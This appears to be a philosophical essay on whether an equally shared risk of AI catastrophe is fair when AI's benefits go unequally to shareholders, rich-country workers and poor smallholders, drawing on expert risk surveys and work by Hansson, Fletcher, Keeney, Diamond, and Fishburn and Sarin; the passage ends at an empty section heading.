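# Shared AI catastrophe risk and unequal AI gains: when is the combination fair?

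## The question and a worked example

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to bring large gains in health, science and wealth. Many of them also think it could cause a catastrophe that, in the worst case, would kill everyone. A catastrophe on that scale would kill a farmer who has never touched a computer along with the head of the company that caused it. The gains, however, may go mostly to the people who build the technology or own shares in it, and to the countries where they live. Whether this combination is fair is a question in the ethics of risk, the part of moral philosophy that asks when some people may expose others to danger.

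The size of a risk does not settle whether it is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common senses of the word. The standard one in many technical fields is an expectation value, the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity, for instance the number of deaths. Two risks can be nearly equal on that measure but differ greatly in who bears them. One example in the entry is a choice between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. A rule that minimises expected deaths selects the first option (0.9 deaths against 1), even though it puts nearly all the danger on one person. The risk of human extinction, by contrast, is spread as evenly as a danger can be. Anyone who finds the distribution of AI risk unfair therefore has to look beyond the danger itself, most obviously to the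 benefits.

### The complaint

A short version of the complaint appears in *the perpetual technological cage*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. The writer had signed a public statement against building superintelligence (AI that significantly outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks) because "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't".

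The author writes that if superintelligence were to benefit all of humanity, "I might accept some risk in building it", partly because it could help reduce other threats to human survival. But the author thinks the benefits would go to the United States, China or both. The author expects whichever country or countries succeed first to stop others from following, much as the first nuclear powers used non-proliferation treaties. They might offer other nations some money and technology in return for cooperation, and they would use force if necessary. Unlike nuclear non-proliferation, which restricted only the means of destruction, a monopoly on superintelligence would restrict invention. Technical progress in the rest of the world could then stop for good, which is the "cage" of the title.

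One commenter doubted that a superintelligence would take orders from any country. The author replied that the argument assumes developers keep control of the system, and agreed that losing control is the primary danger. The complaint therefore combines a future in which developers lose control and everyone suffers the same catastrophe with one in which they keep control and some people gain a great deal while others gain little. The author treats the inequality in the second future as a reason not to risk the first. This reasoning requires only that the gains be very unequal. The forecast of a permanent monopoly is conjecture, and the reasoning does not depend on it.

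### How likely is a catastrophe?

The complaint would matter little if the danger were negligible. Most current estimates put it well above that, although their definitions of catastrophe differ.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within a five-year period. Assuming that AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave a probability of 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Assuming that AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert gave 0.08, 1 and 2 percent for the same dates.

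Some people inside the industry give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI developer Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, the experts gave at least a 10 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. This threshold is lower than Hubinger's, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

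All of these numbers are judgements, not measured frequencies. Saeri and colleagues describe their own results as a summary of what experts believe. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) note in *AI and the falling sky* that there is no empirical record of the kind that exists for asteroid strikes. Forecasters also can't be scored in the usual way, by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that this is not a satisfactory tactic when the event is the death of all humans. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gives a figure of 10 to 20 percent but says that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted by Scribner, 2026, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

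AI researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyses a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers. Their median probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their answers were much closer together, at around 10 percent. Kauk thinks these answers probably echo published human estimates.

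The choice of threshold also matters for fairness. If an event kills a tenth of humanity, wealth or location could well affect who survives, so the claim that everyone faces the same danger is easiest to defend for catastrophes that affect almost everyone. The experts in the Delphi study judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them.

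### Terms

A few terms keep the rest of the argument straight. A dam above a valley town can illustrate most of them.

*Equal exposure* means that the same event is equally likely to kill or ruin each person. If a burst dam would drown the whole town, the banker and the cleaner who live there have equal exposure.

A *risk share* is the part of a risk that falls on one person, considered apart from any benefit. The cleaner's risk share is her chance of drowning, whether or not she uses the dam's electricity.

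A *package* is the combined risks and benefits that one person receives from an activity. The cleaner's package is her chance of drowning and whatever she saves on her electricity bill.

The *baseline* is the situation without the activity, and we measure gains and losses against it. For the town, the baseline is the valley without a dam, which may mean more expensive electricity and perhaps a flood every few springs.

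A person's *net prospect* is their expected well-being with the activity minus their expected well-being without it. Expected well-being is the sum of each possible level of well-being multiplied by its probability. A resident who saves a lot on electricity and runs a tiny risk of drowning has a positive net prospect, while a neighbour who runs the same risk but isn't connected to the grid has a negative one.

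Fairness *ex ante* concerns people's chances before anyone knows the outcome. If two friends toss a coin for a spare concert ticket, the toss is fair in this sense because each has an even chance. Fairness *ex post* concerns how people fare once the outcome is known. By that standard the toss looks less equal, because only one friend hears the concert.

### An invented example

The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers are not real-world estimates. It involves a shareholder in an AI company, an employee in a rich country, and a smallholder (a farmer with a small plot) in a poor country. Each has a level of lifetime well-being without advanced AI and a higher level if AI succeeds. A catastrophe has a 5 percent probability and reduces everyone's well-being to 0.

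| Person | Without advanced AI | If AI succeeds (95%) | If catastrophe occurs (5%) | Expected with AI | Net prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | 80 | 120 | 0 | 114 | +34 |
| Employee | 60 | 66 | 0 | 62.7 | +2.7 |
| Smallholder | 30 | 31 | 0 | 29.45 | −0.55 |

The shareholder's expected well-being with AI is 0.95 × 120 + 0.05 × 0 = 114. Subtracting the baseline of 80 leaves a net prospect of +34. The same steps give +2.7 for the employee and −0.55 for the smallholder.

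All three have equal exposure, but the smallholder has a net expected loss of 0.55 units. The 95 percent chance of gaining 1 unit is worth 0.95, while the 5 percent chance of losing all 30 is an expected loss of 1.5. The total of the three net prospects doesn't show this, because it is +36.15 and nearly all of it comes from the shareholder.

The smallholder's loss is also visible only ex ante. If AI succeeds, she ends up with 31, slightly more than she would have had otherwise. If it fails, she gets 0, like the other two. No one escapes the catastrophe at her expense in either future. But she can object that, before the outcome was known, the gamble was bad for her and very good for the shareholder. A different inequality appears ex post, because success widens the gap between the two of them from 50 units to 89.

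Among other simplifications, the example assumes a perfectly safe baseline, but the real one carries risks of its own. Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a median probability of 15 percent for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and 10 percent for one related to AI. If advanced AI reduced the other dangers, as the LessWrong author thinks it might, everyone's net prospect would improve, and a large enough reduction would make the smallholder's positive.

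The example also assumes that the three people judge risks only by their expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "cautious" for a person who tends to choose the option with the smallest probability of the worst outcomes, even when another option has a higher expected value. A cautious employee might turn down a gamble with an expected value of +2.7 if it carried a 5 percent chance of death.

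Finally, the table measures three very different lives on one scale of well-being, and philosophers and economists have long argued over whether that is possible. The finding that the smallholder expects to lose doesn't depend on comparing her with anyone else, because it weighs how much success would add to her own life against how much a catastrophe would take away. Adding up the three net prospects, or saying that the shareholder gains more than the employee, does require comparing well-being between people.

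The 5 percent probability was also chosen for convenience. It happens to match the panel's median estimate for 2050 under rapid progress, but the panel was estimating the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, while the example assumes that everyone does.

### Four positions

There are four main positions on whether an arrangement like this one is fair. Some people hold that equal exposure is enough to make the risk fair, and that the division of the gains is a separate matter. Others judge the risk and the gains together, so they think an equal risk can be unfair when its benefits are unequal. A third group accepts unequal gains, however large the inequality, as long as every exposed person can expect a net benefit. A fourth group holds that no division of risks and gains is fair unless the people exposed also have a say in whether to run the risk.

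## The view that equal exposure makes the risk fair

People who think equal exposure makes the risk fair treat the danger and the gains as separate problems. They see the division of gains as a question about income and property, which governments can settle with taxes, wage laws and foreign aid. They can still object to the size of a danger. A machine with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone would expose each person to the same risk, and building it would still be indefensible.

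### Nobody is singled out

Most risks that people call unfair fall on a particular group. Suppose a company builds a chemical plant next to a poor district while its directors live upwind. The residents can complain that the company exposed them to a danger it would not have accepted for its directors. Nobody could make that complaint about a catastrophe that killed everyone. The same thought helps explain why a 1 percent risk of death for each of a hundred people can seem fairer than a 90 percent risk for one person.

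If an AI system killed everyone, its developers and their children would die too. Sharing the danger gives developers a strong motive to reduce it. It also gives them an answer to the charge of double standards, since they expose other people only to a risk they accept for their own families.

But the shareholder and the smallholder in the invented example have very different reasons to accept that risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe rose from 5 to 20 percent. The shareholder's expected well-being would be 0.8 × 120 = 96, still well above his baseline of 80. The smallholder's would be 0.8 × 31 = 24.8, below her baseline of 30. The shareholder's willingness to take the gamble shows only that it is a good one for shareholders. He does have a motive to reduce the danger, but if more safety means postponing the gains, he has a reason to stop waiting long before she does, because he loses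 far more from delay.

Defenders can reply that this is a complaint about the gains, since confiscating everything the shareholder stood to win would not in itself make an existing AI system less dangerous to the smallholder. That is true, but the expected gains are part of why the system exists. Without them, the shareholder would have had much less reason to pay for it.

### Goods that call for equal shares

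Another argument for judging the risk by itself begins with things that people think everyone should have equally, however unequal their incomes. A citizen who earns ten times as much as her neighbour still gets one vote, and the law forbids her to buy his. A draft lottery applies the same idea to a burden by giving every eligible person the same chance of having to serve. In the American Civil War a conscript could hire a substitute, and many people resented this as a privilege of the rich.

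The best-known statement of the idea in economics is James Tobin's *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970). Tobin, a Keynesian economist, was willing to let the market set many prices and incomes but wanted to protect certain essentials from the resulting inequality. According to Dimand (2003), in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality: The Legacy of James Tobin*, Tobin combined cash payments to poor people with equal, non-market shares of goods essential to life. Economists call this position specific egalitarianism.

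The political philosopher Michael Walzer defended a related position in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). An essay in The New York Review of Books reduces it to the ideas that each kind of good has its own principle of distribution and that success in one sphere must not allow someone to dominate another. For example, a person who grows rich in the market may keep the money but not use it to buy votes. Arneson's *On complex equality* (2016) mentions jury verdicts as another thing that should not be for sale.

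Bodily safety looks like a good of this kind. Many people who don't object to expensive houses would object if a city built stronger flood walls around those houses because their owners had more to lose. If safety has its own sphere, and the rule in that sphere is equality, then equal exposure satisfies the rule, and whether the shareholder's dividends are fair is a separate question.

Walzer's theory supports this argument less than it first seems to. His spheres have different rules, such as talent for higher education and desert for honours, so someone who puts safety in a separate sphere still has to show that its rule is equality. His ban on domination across spheres can also count against AI developers, since a company that uses its market wealth to endanger everyone is arguably turning success in one sphere into power in another. Defenders can accept this and reply that the fault lies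 in the company's power, and that the risk itself still falls equally on everyone.

Another difficulty is that Tobin's essentials are benefits. An equal ration of food guarantees a poor family something it might otherwise lack, which an equal share of a new danger does not do. Conscription is the closer comparison because it distributes a burden.

### Balancing individual risks

Since about 1980, decision analysts have tried to define a fair distribution of risk mathematically. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) started from the idea that, other things being equal, it may be better to balance the risks to different individuals than to leave some in much greater danger. He noted that two common statistics, the average risk per person and the expected number of deaths, do not promote such a balance.

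Keeney also showed that this preference conflicts with a wish to avoid catastrophes. To see why, suppose engineers can either put a 20 percent risk of death on one of two people or a 10 percent risk on each.

| Risks to the two people | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% each, from independent events | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 10% each, from the same event | 90% | 0% | 10% |

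The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in every row. When the engineers balance two independent risks, they create a 1 percent chance that both people die. Anyone who prefers the balanced risks must therefore accept a wider spread in the number of deaths, which Keeney calls being risk prone. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich 2016) defines the opposite attitude, catastrophe aversion, as a preference for the narrower spread when the expected number of deaths is the same.

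Keeney's proof assumes that individual risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes, where one event often endangers many people. The last row of the table is closer to the AI case. The two risks are as equal there as when they are independent, but the chance of losing everyone is ten times higher. In larger groups too, when each person has the same given chance of death, the number of deaths varies most if everyone lives or dies together. The common cause that guarantees equal exposure to extinction therefore also makes the risk as catastrophic as it can be for the same expected number of deaths.

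Broome (1982) raised a different problem in *Equity in Risk Bearing*. Keeney's method assigns a value to each possible number of deaths and ignores who dies. As Sarin (1983) explains the objection in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, such a method gives the same value to killing a particular person for certain and to tossing a coin to decide which of two people will die. One person dies either way, but the coin toss seems much fairer. Keeney and Robert Winkler (1985) addressed this in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* by adding a measure of ex ante equity.

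### Each person's risk and the number of deaths

Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, use two symbols to keep these matters apart:

- α(i) is the probability that person *i* dies.
- β(k) is the probability that exactly *k* people die.

In the invented AI example, α is 0.05 for everyone. If the population is *n*, β(0) is 0.95, β(*n*) is 0.05, and β is zero for every number in between.

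One of their examples varies α and holds β fixed. A country has two cities with 50 residents each, and a hurricane may destroy one city or the other, killing everyone in it. The government can protect either city completely or divide its budget between them. If the initial chance of a hurricane is 20 percent, complete protection of one city leaves each resident of the other with a 10 percent chance of death. Dividing the budget gives all 100 people a 5 percent chance. Whatever the government does, there is a 10 percent chance that 50 people die and a 90 percent chance that nobody does. Gajdos and his co-authors think equity favours dividing the budget, and that is hard to dispute.

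Their lifeboat example does the reverse. Four passengers are on a sinking boat whose only lifeboat is designed for two. The skipper, who intends to go down with the boat, can hold a fair draw for the two seats, in which case the winners will certainly survive and the losers die. Or he can let all four board, which gives the overloaded lifeboat a 50 percent chance of sinking and killing them all.

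| | Fair draw for two seats | All four board |
|---|---|---|
| Each passenger's chance of death, α | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that nobody dies, β(0) | 0% | 50% |
| Chance that exactly two die, β(2) | 100% | 0% |
| Chance that all four die, β(4) | 0% | 50% |

The draw has six equally likely pairs of losers. Each passenger belongs to three of them, which gives the 50 percent in the first column. The expected number of deaths is two under both plans. A skipper who looked only at individual risks would have no reason to prefer either plan. One who wants to avoid catastrophes will hold the draw, while one who thinks it fairer for people to share a common fate will let everybody board.

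### Reasons to prefer a common fate

One reason to share a fate is to spare people bereavement. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of the four aircraft is defective. Each person has a 25 percent chance of boarding the defective plane whatever the family does. If they take one plane each, one of them will die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a 75 percent chance that they all survive and a 25 percent chance that they all die, leaving none of them to mourn. Schelling thought society should encourage the family to fly together.

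Sharing a common fate also prevents resentment between winners and losers. If the four passengers draw lots for the lifeboat, two have to watch the others row away, whereas if all four board, nobody's survival depends on someone else's death.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues more generally that when everyone is equally well off in every possible outcome, the population resembles a single person taking a risk. If that person would rationally accept the gamble, there is no inequality to justify overruling the choice.

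Gajdos and his co-authors add that it matters how many people a person dies with, which can differ between two distributions with the same α and the same β. In a second shipwreck example, with five passengers, one plan gives a single passenger a 25 percent chance of dying alone, and another gives two passengers a 12.5 percent chance each of dying alone. The overall probability that someone dies alone is the same, but they suggest preferring the first plan because fewer people face that prospect. They also think it reasonable to prefer company in death only if the number of other people who die is not substantial.

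Suppose the world must choose between a 5 percent chance that all 8 billion people die and the certain death of 5 percent of them, picked at random. Each person's risk is 5 percent either way, but the random selection would kill 400 million people and humanity would continue. Even someone who would put all four passengers in the lifeboat might hesitate to choose the shared gamble here. Fleurbaey suspects that people want to avoid catastrophes mainly because they worry about later generations. He sets this worry aside by assuming that his population already includes everyone who matters, including future people. An AI catastrophe that caused human extinction would prevent future people from existing, so the worry applies in full.

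### When the benefits differ

Keeney preferred balanced risks when other things, such as the benefits to individuals, are equal. The hurricane and lifeboat cases meet this condition. Gajdos and his co-authors assume a "homogeneous" society, in which the only relevant difference between people is their exposure to risk. That assumption fails for AI because people also differ in how much they gain from it.

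Suppose four passengers are sailing safely towards a port. One of them, a merchant, will make a fortune if the boat arrives before noon, and the other three are in no hurry. The merchant persuades the skipper to take a shortcut through rocks, with a 5 percent chance of drowning everybody. All four face the same risk, but the other three still have an obvious complaint, because the merchant has gambled with their lives for his own profit.

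Fleurbaey's argument for a common fate can't be used to answer them, because it requires everyone to be equally well off in every outcome. These passengers are equally well off only if the boat sinks. In the invented AI example, the population likewise resembles a single person only after a catastrophe, when everyone is dead and has a well-being of 0. Success gives the three people 120, 66 and 31.

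The comparison with conscription has the same weakness. A draft lottery seems fair partly because the army defends the whole country. If the government held an equally random draft to guard one family's mines, the conscripts could still object.

Keeney himself considered who receives the benefits. The abstract of a companion paper from the same year, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, gives as its motivating problem a power plant or similar project that endangers a small group while a different group benefits. The risk from AI falls on everyone, but the benefits may still go mainly to a minority.

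Defenders have two replies. The first is that the unfairness on the boat lies in the merchant's profit, so the remedy is to tax or divide it. But the other passengers could object even if he had earned the money honestly and paid every tax he owed. They want to know why he was entitled to endanger them for it, and a fair tax code only determines how much of it he may keep.

The better reply is that if benefits can make a risk fair, a rich company could endanger poor people and put matters right by paying them. Poor people often accept dangerous work for little money because they need the money badly. A rule that safety must be equal, whatever people receive in exchange, would protect them from such bargains. This is a good reason to object to unequal exposure even when people are compensated. But the defence of AI developers requires that equal exposure be fair without compensation, and that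 does not follow.

### Diamond's argument for equal chances

One possible way to fill this gap is the economist Peter Diamond's 1967 argument about equal chances. Epstein and Segal (1992) present it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* as a choice for a government that has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. The government can give the good to A or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If the good adds 1 unit of well-being to whoever gets it, the total gain is 1 either way.

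Diamond was criticising John Harsanyi, who had argued that society should rank risky policies by adding up people's expected well-being. The gift to A and the coin toss are equally good by that method. Diamond objected that only the coin toss gives B a "fair shake". The toss gives each citizen an expected 0.5 units, while the gift gives A 1 unit and B nothing. Mark Machina, a decision theorist, later made a similar point with the example of a mother who has one present for two children and would rather toss a coin than choose between them.

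*Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) describes Harsanyi's reply that a "great lottery of life" had already determined who would be A and who would be B before the government acted. Someone who didn't yet know whether they would be A or B would have an even chance of the good under both policies, so the extra coin toss would add nothing. But B knows who he is, so a lottery that took place before he was born is no consolation to him.

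Diamond's numbers represent each person's well-being, including all the good and bad effects of a policy. He wanted A and B to have equal prospects of overall well-being, which can be unequal even when their chances of one particular misfortune are equal. In the invented AI example, everyone has a 5 percent chance of death, but the shareholder's expected well-being is 114 and the smallholder's is 29.45. The gap between them has grown from 50 before AI to 84.55, so by Diamond's standard, AI has made their prospects less equal.

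Giving people equal prospects can even require exposing them to different risks. Without AI, the shareholder's well-being is 80 and the smallholder's is 30. If death counts as 0, a government could equalise their expected well-being by giving the shareholder a 62.5 percent chance of death and the smallholder none, since 0.375 × 80 = 30.

Defenders of equal exposure can point out that nobody proposes endangering rich people to make society fairer. If fairness were only a matter of equal overall prospects, doing so would make society fairer in at least one respect. The idea seems grotesque, perhaps because people regard bodily safety as a separate good that governments shouldn't trade against income. But a simpler explanation is that endangering rich people does nothing for poor people.

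### Endangering people who were safe

The view that equal exposure makes a risk fair is open to what philosophers call the levelling-down objection. If a burst dam would flood only the lower half of a town, engineers could equalise the danger by digging a channel to carry the water to the upper half as well. Everyone would then run the same risk, but the channel would make the upper half less safe without making the lower half any safer.

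Sarin's measure of ex ante equity gives the best possible score whenever everyone faces the same risk, however large. The measure is the sum of the absolute differences between each person's probability of death and the average, and a smaller sum means a fairer distribution. If one of two residents has a 10 percent chance of death and the other has none, the average is 5 percent and the sum is 10 percentage points. If both have a 10 percent chance, the sum is zero, as it would be if both had a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance.

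This objection has practical relevance for AI. Suppose a developer could confine a dangerous experiment to an island of volunteers. The risk would be extremely unequal, because only the volunteers would bear it. Running the same experiment where it could kill anyone on Earth would make the risk perfectly equal. If we judged the two options only by how equally they spread the risk, we would prefer the second, which endangers 8 billion more people.

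Sarin's full model includes the number of deaths and whether people end up with equal outcomes, as well as equal exposure to risk, so a large enough increase in expected deaths outweighs the gain in equality. A defender of the equal-exposure view can likewise say that the worldwide experiment is fairer in one respect but much worse overall.

A more cautious defender could apply the principle only when the total danger is fixed, as in the hurricane example, where the government can't reduce the expected number of deaths and has to decide only who will bear the risk. With this restriction, the principle doesn't count digging the channel as fair, because digging adds to the danger. I think this is the most defensible form of the view, but it does little to settle whether developers may create a new danger. The smallholder can agree that if AI must carry a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, it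 is fairer for everyone to bear it than for her village to bear it alone, and still ask what she is getting in return.

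## The view that fairness belongs to the whole package

People who judge the risk and the gains together think the smallholder is asking the right question. In their view, whether a 5 percent chance of death is fair depends on what the person bearing it gets in return. Keeney preferred balanced risks on the assumption that everyone receives equal benefits, while this position addresses cases where the benefits are unequal.

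### A right with exceptions

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) starts from the premise that each person has a right not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm, such as damage to her health or property. Other considerations can override this right.

It needs exceptions because without them almost everything would stop. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the residents' chance of dying, so a single resident could forbid all traffic. One obvious exception is for very small probabilities, but the philosopher Robert Nozick identified a difficulty with this in 1974. If stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, then rights have no minimum size of harm, and it is hard to see why they should have a minimum probability of harm. Requiring everyone's consent would work no better, because neighbours could veto each other's cars and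 coal fires, creating what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

He therefore asks when someone may override the right, and calls this the exemption problem. Risk analysts usually answer that a risk is acceptable if its total benefits outweigh its total costs. Hansson rejects this answer using the case of a polluting factory in Sweden. The country as a whole gains more than it loses, but the neighbours bear the entire health risk and receive only a small part of the gains. Under the same rule, AI in the invented example would be acceptable because the total gain is positive, regardless of who received it.

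The opposite extreme is to allow a risk only if it brings a greater benefit to the person who bears it. The smallholder's expected loss of 0.55 would then be enough to prohibit AI. But this rule would also prohibit driving, since a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from strangers' car journeys.

Hansson solves the problem of driving with an exchange. Each person accepts the danger from other people's cars in return for being allowed to drive her own, and everyone can come out ahead. He generalises this into a rule that permits a risk when several people run the same risk within one system and the system's benefits to each of them outweigh it. Equal exposure isn't enough to satisfy this rule. All three people in the example run the same 5 percent risk, but the rule still forbids AI because the smallholder doesn't gain from it.

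Even this rule is too strict for a modern economy, because it lets people trade a risk only for another of the same kind. Suppose a factory near your home makes a product you never use, while a distant factory makes one you use every day. Some of the distant factory's neighbours may use only the product made near you. You and they bear risks for each other's benefit, even though the chemicals, factories and products differ. Hansson therefore widens the rule again, so that a person may be exposed to a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

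### Advantage and equity

Hansson's last revision responds to the example of a society with two classes of worker. The upper class leads a protected life, while the lower class does all the dangerous jobs and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Everyone gains from this system, so the rule as it stands would permit it. Hansson thinks the lower class can still complain, so he adds a requirement that the system be equitable, meaning that each exposed person receives a fair share of its advantages.

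The final criterion therefore requires the system both to leave the exposed person better off and to give her a fair share of what it produces. The invented AI example fails the first requirement, at least if we count only the effects of AI.

To isolate the demand for equity, suppose success would raise the smallholder's well-being to 32 instead of 31. Her expected well-being with AI is then 0.95 × 32 = 30.4, which gives her a net prospect of +0.4. Everyone now expects to gain, and the total is 37.1 units. The shareholder gets 34 of them, or about 92 percent, and the smallholder gets about 1 percent. On Hansson's view, the smallholder is now in the position of the lower class, though some people would call the arrangement fair because nobody expects to lose.

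He calls his criterion preliminary and doesn't say how to measure a fair share. If gains were equal, each of the three people would get about 12.4 units. If gains were proportional to what each person had before, the smallholder would get about 6.5, the employee 13.1 and the shareholder 17.5. The smallholder's gain of 0.4 and the employee's gain of 2.7 are far below their fair shares on either measure, so we can find the example inequitable without choosing between the two.

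A defender of the shareholder might argue that fair shares depend on contribution, and that the shareholder put up the money. This is a serious alternative, and many people think about business profits this way. But the smallholder can answer that she contributes too, by bearing a risk to her safety, and that nobody has priced her contribution.

The criterion also changes what a developer has to prove. Under the usual rule, the developer only has to show that the risk is acceptable in total. Hansson would require reasons why a particular person, whom he calls Ms. Smith, may be exposed to it. For a risk to everyone alive, that is a very demanding standard. But he applies it to the whole system, so Ms. Smith can lose from some parts if she gains enough from others. Without that allowance, the standard might bring back the stalemate, because somebody will lose from almost any large project.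 How much the allowance permits depends on what we count as the system.

### Sharing a danger and returning it

The driving case depends on reciprocity, since each driver imposes on others the kind of risk that they impose on her. The legal scholar George Fletcher had already used this idea in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) to explain when accident victims have a right to compensation. He argued that they have this right when their injury results from a nonreciprocal risk, one greater in degree and different in order from the risks they impose in return. Two aircraft flying near each other create reciprocal risks of collision, so neither pilot owes the other compensation unless one of them is careless. An aircraft flying over houses creates a nonreciprocal risk, because the people in the houses don't endanger the aircraft.

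A pilot who crashes into a house will probably die along with the people inside, but Fletcher still counts the risk as nonreciprocal, since sharing a danger is different from endangering each other. AI developers are in the pilot's position. They would die in the same catastrophe as the smallholder, but nothing she does on her farm could kill them.

The law makes the risk of driving reciprocal by giving everybody the same permission, but this would not work for advanced AI because the smallholder has no means of building it. If other people used the permission, they would also make her position much worse. Ten projects that each carried an independent 5 percent chance of killing everyone would together carry a chance of about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Drivers can trade a risk for the same kind of risk because each extra car adds only a little danger. Anything the smallholder receives in return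 for the risk from AI therefore has to be something other than permission to impose the same risk.

Fletcher bases his account on a principle modelled on John Rawls's first principle of justice. Fletcher's principle gives everyone a right to the maximum security compatible with the same security for everyone else. An extinction risk from AI is consistent with equal security, because it makes everyone less safe by the same amount. But if AI creates more danger than it removes, the risk violates the requirement of maximum security, because everyone could have had the same, higher level of security.

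This violation would not lead Fletcher to ban the activity. He accepts that society may often need to distribute risk disproportionately, and he treats compensation as a substitute for the victim's lost security. But nobody would be left to pay or be paid after human extinction. People exposed to that risk can be compensated only before the catastrophe, or if it never happens, so the benefits of the activity become central.

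In Fletcher's theory, the social usefulness of a risky activity has no bearing on whether the victim deserves compensation. Adam Slavny disagrees. In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, he finds no compelling moral rationale for relying on nonreciprocity and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk and how the activity's benefits are distributed. For example, an air ambulance imposes a nonreciprocal risk on the village beneath its flight path, but the villagers have much less to complain about if they are the patients it carries.

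Both considerations count against the developers in the invented example. The developers could avoid the risk by not building the system, but the smallholder can't avoid it by moving house or taking more care, and most of the gains go to the shareholder.

### The envy test

Decision analysts compare packages more formally. In *Fairness and Social Risk I*, Fishburn and Sarin (1994) study benefit-risk profiles, which describe the benefits and risks for each member of a population, and tie fairness to envy. In this technical sense, one person envies another if she would rather have the other person's package than her own. A distribution passes the envy test if nobody envies anybody.

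Each person judges both packages by her own preferences, so the test doesn't require comparing one person's well-being with another's. Under the test, large income inequalities can also be fair. A deep-sea diver may earn twice as much as a clerk but run a far greater risk of death. If neither would trade both job and wage with the other, neither envies the other, and the diver's extra pay is balanced by the extra danger.

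When everyone runs the same risk, nothing of this kind can happen. Let *r* be the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and let *u* be the value that the smallholder places on each outcome. With benefits *b*, her package is worth:

(1 − *r*) × *u*(*b*) + *r* × *u*(death)

If she swapped packages with the shareholder, she would get his benefits but keep the same *r*. The part of the formula about death would be the same before and after the swap, so it drops out of the comparison. What she would gain from the swap is:

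(1 − *r*) × [*u*(his benefits) − *u*(her benefits)]

As long as the catastrophe isn't certain, this difference is positive whenever she prefers his benefits to hers. A larger common risk makes the difference smaller but can't reverse it. So if people share the same risk, they envy each other's packages exactly when they prefer each other's benefits, and their equal exposure doesn't cancel an inequality in the benefits.

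The formula assumes that the smallholder maximises expected value, but the result also holds under weaker assumptions. Someone who expects the world to end soon may prefer cash to a pension, but she will still envy anyone whose benefits she would rather have at that level of risk.

The shareholder might say that he runs a risk the smallholder doesn't, because he could lose his investment. That possibility belongs in his package, and if it were bad enough, she would not want to trade places with him. But it is a financial risk, so he can't claim, as the diver can, that he earns more because he is in greater danger of dying.

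The test allows people to receive different benefits. If AI led to a cure for one person's cancer and a better hearing aid for another, each might prefer their own package to the other's, and both packages would pass. Packages fail the test when some people receive a great deal of something nearly everyone wants, such as money, and others receive very little of anything.

Like Sarin's measure of ex ante equity, the test does not take into account the size of a common risk. Suppose three people each have a well-being of 50 without AI and would each have 60 if it succeeded. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, their expected well-being with AI is 59.4. If the risk is 50 percent, it is 30, which is 20 less than without AI. Nobody envies anyone else in either case. If the catastrophe were certain, even the shareholder's and the smallholder's packages would be equal in value and would pass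 the test.

An envy test works well for dividing something that already exists, such as an inheritance. But people want less risk as well as a fair division of it, so the test needs a separate limit on how much danger anyone may create. Hansson's demand for advantage provides one such limit. At a 50 percent risk, even the shareholder's expected well-being falls to 60, below his baseline of 80, so the project would be to no one's advantage. The envy test is therefore best understood as one way to spell out Hansson's demand for equity.

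A sequel, *Fairness and Social Risk II* (Fishburn and Sarin, 1997), extends the analysis to envy between groups, using measures that allow for the different ways a group might divide its benefits and risks among its members. This division matters in any comparison between countries. Two countries of the same size could receive the same total gain from AI, but one might spread it widely while the other gave it all to a few families. Most people in the second country would then prefer to live in the first, even though neither country had reason to envy the other's total.

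### One good or all of them

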